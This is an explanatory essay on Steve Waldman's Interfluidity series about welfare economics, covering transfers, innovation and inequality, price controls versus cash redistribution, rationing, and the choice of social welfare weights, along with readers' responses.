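Waldman partly answers this objection himself. He accepts that in practice there is no time "before" the market, because markets run continuously. Wealth also keeps shifting, so he concludes that transfers must be continuous too, to keep the distribution within an acceptable range. His position is therefore closer to ordinary taxes and benefits than the comparison with a letter suggests, since a tax collected too late to affect this year's output can still affect next year's. His argument is stronger against a long delay, in which firms spend decades building for one distribution before anyone shares out the gains.

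### Wren-Lewis on transfers

The economist Simon Wren-Lewis had raised a more basic problem in May 2014, in Mainly Macro's *Or is economics inherently right wing?*. The second theorem relies on lump-sum transfers, but he objected that "there are no lump sum transfers". Lump-sum transfers are payments that people can't change by behaving differently. An income tax isn't one, because people can pay less of it by earning less.

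He adds that society has no yearly date for deciding on the best distribution of income, so if a policy makes the rich richer, the only realistic chance of undoing the inequality is to attach compensation to the policy itself. People will then see that the compensation is tied to the policy and change their behaviour, which causes the kind of lost output that Hicks wanted economists to count.

This is a problem for Waldman too, since he also relies on transfers. Suppose that equalising wealth in advance discourages people so much that 4 of the 20 units of resources go unused. The economy then makes 16 loaves, and each man gets 8, worth 16 to him, which is no better than late sharing. So in this example, early redistribution is better only if it wastes less than a fifth of the economy's resources.

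But late sharing looks this good only because nobody expected it. A government can surprise people this way once, or perhaps twice. After that, they will expect to share whatever they make, and late transfers will discourage them too. The economy will then have both the lost output and the unwanted pools.

Wren-Lewis also mentions in passing that if the richest 1% become richer, even without taking anything from anyone else, they may gain political power and use it to redistribute income towards themselves. Waiting to share the gains is therefore risky, because the people who gain first may be able to block the sharing later.

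A commenter under the post argued that economists shouldn't reject a workable policy because an unworkable one would be better for everyone. In theory, a government might abolish the minimum wage and compensate everyone who lost out, leaving nobody worse off, but the commenter said nobody had ever drafted a law to do this. The minimum wage therefore counts as efficient in practice, though that doesn't make it a good policy.

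### When would the poor prefer innovation?

All this concerns known technologies, but Part 3 on Interfluidity ends with what Waldman calls a speculative thought experiment about inventing new ones. Inventions push the utility possibilities curves outward, so everyone can have more. After enough rounds of improvement, the new technology can beat all the old ones, whichever one the economy started with. If society also shared the gains in the best possible way, the original choice would hardly matter. A technological optimist could then say that progress will eventually fix whatever is wrong today.

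Waldman doubts that society would share the gains so well. He supposes instead that innovation leaves everyone's share of wealth about the same, and that politicians treat innovation and redistribution as alternatives. Some people promise that invention will end poverty, and others think redistribution is surer. He asks when the poorer party would have good reason to choose innovation.

His test requires innovation to leave both parties better off than they could be under any redistribution, or any other choice among today's technologies. In our example, the most Kaldor could win from a fight over shares is the whole economy, which is 10 loaves and 10 pools, worth 30. Suppose inventions improve baking and building at the same rate, and the economy grows 2% a year. If Kaldor has half the wealth, the economy must double before his share is worth as much as the whole economy is now, which takes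 35 years. If he has a tenth, it must grow tenfold, which takes 116 years, while Hicks, with the other nine-tenths, waits only a little over five. If Kaldor has nothing, no amount of growth is enough.

Few people expect to win everything. If Kaldor hopes only for an equal split, the economy must grow fivefold before his tenth is worth as much as half of today's economy, which still takes 81 years.

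Waldman gives three reasons why equality favours innovation when people have similar tastes:

1. Equality limits what either side could win from a fight. If each man has 10 units, neither can gain more than 10. If Kaldor has 2, he can gain 18.
2. The technology that people choose under equality is at least as close to passing the test as the one they would choose under inequality, so innovation has a head start.
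3. The easiest way to pass the test is with equal shares. In our example, the economy only has to double. With any other split, the poorer man has to wait for more growth than that.

As wealth becomes more unequal, Waldman expects the losers to see talk of innovation as a "fig-leaf" and the winners to preach innovation more fervently. He suggests that the best way to win support for new technology may be to deal with distribution first.

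### Problems with the thought experiment

Waldman admits that technological change may alter people's shares, which could make innovation much less attractive to the poor. Suppose the economy doubles, but a machine replaces Kaldor's trade and his share falls from 10% to 4%. He is worse off, with the equivalent of 1.6 units where he used to have 2. An invention could also raise his share, in which case he would need far less growth.

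Waldman also admits that a society can have both innovation and redistribution. If Kaldor's share stays at a tenth and the economy doubles, Kaldor has twice as much, so he has reason to object to the inventions only when somebody offers them in place of redistribution. The thought experiment is therefore a better explanation of why poor people might distrust promises about innovation than of why they might oppose innovation itself.

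A more technical problem is that Waldman's argument compares distances on a diagram of utilities, and distances mean nothing when the utilities are ordinal. A reader called Zaq pointed out in a comment on part 4 at Interfluidity that the angles of Waldman's lines aren't well defined either. Waldman agreed that the 45-degree line needn't represent equality. After another reader, Eric L, objected, Waldman accepted that the choice of scale matters for his argument about public support for markets, but said any scale that preserves the order would do for the rest of the series.

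That can't be quite right for the innovation argument as he draws it, and he had warned in part 3 that the distances in the drawing might be misleading. But the argument doesn't depend on those distances. Kaldor can say whether he would rather have a tenth of a larger economy or all of today's, and we can measure growth in loaves and pools. The economy still has to grow tenfold in one case and double in the other, whatever numbers we use for utility.

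The thought experiment also leaves out how inequality affects the supply of inventions. Waldman says in part 4 that markets with some inequality seem to encourage technological development, which weighs against his conclusion in part 3. A commenter on Mainly Macro argued that inequality can hold it back, because inventions with high development costs need many customers who can afford them. In a society with a tiny rich class, the rich might have sedan chairs and leeches instead of air travel and cancer treatment. Neither Waldman nor the commenter gives evidence, and both effects may be real.

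### Which goods get cheaper?

The growth figures above apply when baking and building improve together. Suppose only building improves, so that each unit of resources now makes two pools. Hicks can have 16 pools instead of 8, and his utility rises from 28 to 36. Kaldor's 2 units still buy only 2 loaves, which are worth 4 to him. He could buy 4 pools instead, but they would also be worth 4, so he gains nothing.

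Official statistics could easily fail to show this. The economy's original output of 12 loaves and 8 pools used to cost 20 and now costs 16. A price index based on that basket would fall by a fifth, and real income in Kaldor's sense would appear to rise by 25%.

Waldman makes a similar argument about American statistics in Interfluidity's *Real purchasing power over time is not economic welfare over time* (2025). Statisticians calculate the real income of the median household with a price index based on average spending. Richer households account for a disproportionate share of that spending, so the index gives too much weight to what they buy. Necessities have tended to rise in price faster than other goods in recent decades, so he thinks the figures overstate how much the median household has gained. He accepts that the bias would reverse if necessities became relatively cheaper.

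In the same essay, Waldman also questions an assumption of the 2014 thought experiment, that technological improvement lets everyone be better off. He describes a suburban commuter who drives twenty miles to work. A century ago, a similar worker might have walked or taken a streetcar to a job much closer to home. The modern commuter buys far more transport, and at a very low price by the standards of 1925, but he needs it to get a comparable job. Waldman allows that people may have moved to the suburbs because they preferred them, and says that figures on purchasing power can't show whether they did. If he is right about the commuter, though, even tenfold growth might not be enough to meet Kaldor's criterion, because the commuter might also need more goods to live as well as before.

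## If distribution must be decided, who decides it, and by what means?

Waldman's claim that distribution comes first does not settle how a government should change the distribution. One approach, based on the second welfare theorem, is to transfer money and let prices adjust. But governments also redistribute by fixing prices, and Waldman argued in a May 2014 Interfluidity post that this can be good policy when wealth is very unequal.

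### Price controls or cash?

Waldman starts with one buyer and one seller. If they are about equally rich, the market-clearing price probably produces the most welfare. A price ceiling may do better if the seller is much richer, and a price floor may do better if the buyer is. So rent control could be good policy where landlords are wealthy, as could a minimum wage where workers are poor, even if the minimum wage eliminates some jobs.

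In the earlier market with three buyers and three sellers, the $4 ceiling raised the buyers' surplus from $5 to $6 and cut the sellers' from $5 to $1. It therefore raises total welfare only if a dollar is worth more than four times as much to the buyers as to the sellers. With logarithmic welfare, this means the sellers must be more than four times as rich as the buyers.

That calculation assumes that the keenest buyer gets the only item on sale, but at $4 all three buyers want it. If chance decides who gets it, their total surplus averages $4, less than without the ceiling. Only the $6 buyer gains, with a one-in-three chance of getting an item that used to be too expensive. Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026) estimate that in the American gasoline crisis of the 1970s, the loss from fuel going to the wrong buyers was roughly 1 to 9 times the deadweight loss in the textbook diagram. Sellers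 can also respond to a ceiling by cutting quality, as when a landlord stops making repairs. In *The Upside-down Economics of Regulated and Otherwise Rigid Prices*, Mulligan and Tsui (2016) find that producers can even gain from a ceiling when quality adjusts.

A commenter called A L told Waldman to redistribute wealth and leave prices alone. The example supports this. If the market clears and the government moves $1 from the sellers to the buyers, the buyers have the same $6 as under the ceiling at its best, but the sellers have $4 instead of $1. Even if the government took $4 from the sellers, wasted $3 and gave the buyers only $1, both groups would do as well as under the ceiling.

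Other commenters replied that A L had missed the point. One said Waldman was making a second-best argument, about what to do when the ideal policy isn't available. Another, like the commenter on Mainly Macro, argued for workable policies over ideal ones because it is much easier to build a political movement for a higher minimum wage than for a new land tax.

This seems right as a reading of Waldman, who wrote that he was attacking inequality, not market clearing. He hasn't since argued for price controls in general. In *Price rationing* (Interfluidity, 2023), he says that markets can nearly always ration designer handbags by price, but that food, water and housing need case-by-case judgement when they are scarce.

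### When rationing can beat cash

Economists have since worked out when a second-best argument of this kind holds. In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) study a market in which the planner can't see how much each person wants the good or how much an extra dollar means to them. The planner tries to maximise total utility, knowing people will choose what suits them best. As Dworczak and colleagues explain in a 2018 version, the second welfare theorem fails here because this information is private and people can refuse to take part.

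Dworczak and colleagues find that if one side of the market is much poorer than the other, the planner should tax each trade and give the proceeds to the poorer side in equal cash sums. If inequality is large among the buyers or among the sellers, they find that price controls may be best, even though they cause rationing. This partly corrects Waldman. His case of rich landlords and poor tenants seems to call for a tax and cash payments, while his bridge, where rich and poor drivers compete for the same places, is a better candidate for rationing.

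A larger version of the bridge example shows how rationing can leave poor people better off than a toll. The bridge has 100 places. A hundred rich drivers would each pay up to $20 to cross, and a hundred poor drivers would each pay up to $10. Another 300 people, all comfortably off, don't want to cross. A $20 toll raises $2,000, and since the city can't tell who is poor, it gives all 500 people $4 each. If the city instead holds a free lottery among those who want to cross, each poor driver has an even chance of a place worth $10 to them, an average gain of $5.

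The poor drivers prefer the lottery because most of the toll money goes to people who don't need it. But the lottery produces less total benefit, $1,500 instead of $2,000. It is better only if a dollar to a poor driver counts more than six times as much as a dollar to anyone else. The city must also forbid resale. Otherwise the other 300 people would enter the lottery to sell any places they won, and a poor driver's ticket would be worth $4 at most.

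If the city knew who was poor, it could pay each poor driver $20 from the tolls and would have no reason to hold a lottery. A tax office does know roughly who is poor. This is the idea behind the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem of 1976, which *Fair Commodity Taxation* (2026) gives as one of two standard arguments against redistributing through goods markets (the other comes from the welfare theorems). Suppose everyone has the same tastes, those tastes don't depend on how much a person works, and the government has designed its income tax as well as it can. The government can then learn from people's purchases only how much money they have, which the tax office already knows, so taxing some goods more than others adds nothing. Even if rich and poor people buy bread and pools in different proportions, that alone is no reason to tax pools.

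Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, extend the theorem to people with different tastes. They find that governments should leave goods markets alone if three conditions hold:

1. Having more money doesn't change how much people want the good.
2. The planner's reasons for helping some people more than others depend only on their ability to earn.
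3. People who can earn more are no more or less likely to want the good.

The result fails if any of these three conditions fails, and all three are demanding. In a simple version of their model, the best policy may include subsidies for people on low incomes, handing out goods directly, or different tax rates on different goods. So an income tax weakens the case for intervening in particular markets but doesn't remove it. Their result also doesn't support price controls in general. Kominers, one of the economists behind both papers, warned on ScienceBlog that raising drivers' pay above the market rate makes rides more expensive, so customers take fewer rides and drivers work fewer hours.

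A government also has to know why some people offer less than others. Mäkimattila (2026), in *Inequality-Aware Regulation*, considers a monopoly that sells several qualities of a product. If low bids mostly reflect low incomes, the regulator should make the firm offer a cheap basic version and let it price the better versions as it likes. New York has a rule like this for broadband. But if high bids reflect greater need, it can be best to require a subsidised premium version instead. On Waldman's bridge, a $60 bid from a patient with $1,000 reflects both need and poverty, so a regulator couldn't choose between these policies from the bid alone.

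### Would the poor prefer a lottery to the market?

In Part 4 of his Interfluidity series, Waldman asks when voters would turn against markets. He compares the market with a lottery that picks any feasible outcome with equal probability, including wasteful ones. A poor person has little to lose from the lottery compared with a rich one, and so may rationally support rent control or free parking, which partly randomise who gets what, while knowing that they are inefficient. Waldman calculates that in a large economy, people prefer the market if they have at least about 69% of an equal share.

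The essay leaves the mathematics to separate notes, but the figure is almost certainly the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693. Suppose n people can share a total income of up to n, so that an equal share is 1. If every feasible division is equally likely, the probability that a particular person gets more than t is (1 − t/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−t), which is one half when t is 0.693. The median result of the lottery is therefore 69% of an equal share, and someone with that income is as likely to gain as to lose. With two people the median is 59%, and with ten it is 67%.

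However, Waldman assumes that people are risk-neutral, which means they compare average results, not the chances of gaining and losing. The average result is n/(n + 1) of an equal share, which is close to 100% in a large economy. Someone with 80% of an equal share would lose from the lottery 55% of the time but should still choose it, because the possible gains are larger. The threshold for risk-neutral people is therefore close to 100%.

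People who dislike risk would accept less. If utility is the square root of income, the threshold is 79%, and if it is the logarithm, the threshold is 56%. Waldman's conclusion about voters depends on which threshold is used. He notes that the median American household had 71.6% of the mean income in 2012, and probably less than 69% if the survey had fully counted top incomes. On his figure, the typical voter was about to turn against markets. If the threshold were 100%, typical voters almost everywhere would have turned against them long ago, since a few very high incomes pull the mean above the median. The typical American was still fairly safely in favour if the threshold was 56%. Waldman tells readers not to take the number too seriously, and it can't support a prediction about voters.

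The lottery's result also depends on the scale used for utility, as Eric L persuaded Waldman. Recording ordinal utility as the square root of income changes nobody's rankings, but if every combination of these new numbers is equally likely, the even-odds threshold falls from 69% to about 45% of mean income.

Waldman therefore restricted the thought experiment to utilities that describe people's attitudes to risk, where only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. The experiment also assumes that all utilities are equally likely, which he called "a very contestable simplifying assumption". He said it might be more reasonable to treat all divisions of goods as equally likely instead.

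### Who sets the weights?

In part 5 of his Interfluidity series, Waldman leaves distribution to politics, as Kaldor did, but wants politicians to settle broad questions, such as how much equality is worth if it weakens the incentive to produce. He thinks they handle these better than case-by-case decisions about who gets what, which they make badly. Economists would turn the answers into social welfare functions and work out which policy does best under each. Political parties could then revise their functions if they disliked the results. Economists could also study what a country's existing policies seem to maximise and compare that with its stated ideals.

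A society can choose a social welfare function by adopting a cardinal measure of welfare and deciding how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the function isn't derived from ordinal rankings alone.

Some governments have used income weights to do a simple version of this. An analyst divides the median income by a person's income, raises the result to a chosen power, and multiplies that person's gains and losses by the resulting weight. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, uses a power of 1.3. In the United States, the November 2023 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analysing regulations, allowed weights with a power of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke that version and bring back the one from 2003, which has no such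 weights.

Suppose a policy costs people on twice the median income $100 and gives people on half the median $60. Without weights, it loses $40. With the British power of 1.3, each dollar counts as 2.46 for the poorer group and 0.41 for the richer one, so the weighted benefit is 148 and the weighted cost is 41. The policy would pass even if the poorer group received only $17. The $4 price ceiling, which fails without weights, would also pass if the sellers' incomes were more than 2.9 times the buyers' and the keenest buyer got the item.

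Neither result means that the policy is good. A cash transfer could give the buyers the same $1 at a much lower cost to the sellers, and the weights are useful only if somebody thinks to compare the two policies. Landsburg's advice to look for a better policy therefore applies to weighted sums too. Waldman's proposal also gives him no procedural complaint against the American decision of 2025, because counting every dollar equally is also a social welfare function, and an elected government chose it.

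### Can a theory shape the people it describes?

Any set of weights might be wrong, because one person might feel joy and grief so intensely that everyone else's feelings hardly count in comparison (philosophers call this person a utility monster). Waldman replies that this doesn't matter, because social theories partly shape people's preferences and behaviour. He calls them performative, meaning they become accurate when people can and will act as they describe.

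His example is a dispute about inflation. Christian Broda and John Romalis had argued that prices rose faster for the rich than for the poor, so official figures overstated the growth of inequality. They estimated separate utility functions for different income groups. If a society took those functions as its guide to welfare, cheap hot dogs might be worth nothing to the rich, and a steep rise in the price of caviar could justify payments from the poor to the rich. If the society instead insisted on one function for everybody, the rich could switch to hot dogs and would need no help. Waldman prefers the second approach but admits that it will work badly if the rich would really rather die than eat hot dogs. (He later added that the inflation research might itself be mistaken.)

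The argument works better for tastes than for needs. A society can perhaps teach people to expect similar lives, but treating a person in chronic pain as average won't relieve the pain. The argument also weakens the liberal premise from part 1, that what people choose is good for them. If a government can shape what people want, it could raise measured welfare by teaching the poor to want less, and the premise would no longer give grounds for objecting. Waldman does accept that facts about human behaviour limit which theories people will follow.

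In a letter that Waldman quotes, the economist Peter Dorman had argued that the worst mistake is wanting a single theory that both explains behaviour and judges policy, and that economics would improve if people pursued the two tasks separately. A commenter on the May post, evidently Dorman since he jokes about "dormanomics", adds that he no longer believes in utility at all. According to Coyle (2023), the two tasks became entangled when economists developed their tools for judging outcomes together with their models of people who maximise utility. Waldman agrees that an explanation can't supply a judgement, but he wants the two to stay connected, because a society can't live by rules that its people won't follow.

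### Why trust politics with the decision?

The commenter Morgan Warstler called it "willful naivety" to expect political institutions to settle distribution fairly, because, he argued, the most powerful fifth of any society has always built its systems to suit itself. Waldman's essays give this objection some support. In part 4, he notes that one could protect markets from a hostile median voter by giving poorer voters less influence. If wealth already buys influence, as Wren-Lewis feared, then the wealthy will help choose the weights used to judge the existing distribution.

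Other readers doubted that the scheme was practical. On MetaFilter, the user sfenders found it hard to imagine politicians debating mathematical welfare functions. A commenter on part 5 asked for one example of economic prediction reliable enough to do what Waldman wanted, and thought that economists had been wrong about the minimum wage, tax cuts and the costs of regulation. Waldman had acknowledged that he was assuming, "perhaps heroically", a good grasp of the facts. A factual error could matter as much as the choice of weights. If economists wrongly predict that a minimum wage will eliminate no jobs, the policy will be judged on the wrong effects whichever welfare function is used.

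A contributor to Econlib rejects social welfare functions as a "zombie idea" that good economists are as free to ignore as astrology. But economists can ignore them only if they also stop recommending policies that hurt somebody. An economist who recommends such a policy has to weigh the losses somehow, and writing the weights down lets the losers see them. This is probably the best argument for Waldman's proposal, and it doesn't depend on politicians being wise.

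### How did readers receive the essays?

Brad DeLong of Berkeley was the most prominent economist to promote the series. On 9 June 2014, while Waldman was still writing it, DeLong posted an extract from part 1 on the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's site as an *Evening Must-Read*. He republished the essays there as *Weekend reading* on 27 February 2016. Both posts misspelt Waldman's name. In part 5, Waldman had used DeLong's remark that modern economics is in good shape if understood as a doctrine that legitimates a particular political theory. The technology writer Eugene Wei also recommended the May post on his blog, saying it raised "some great points" about a widely accepted principle.

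In the comments on part 5, Eric L, a sympathetic reader, kept hoping somebody would defend the welfare theorems but couldn't think what they would say, since Waldman had relied on such uncontroversial material. Jay Jeffers, also sympathetic, asked what the series offered people who were already skeptical of textbook economics, but nobody in the thread answered him.
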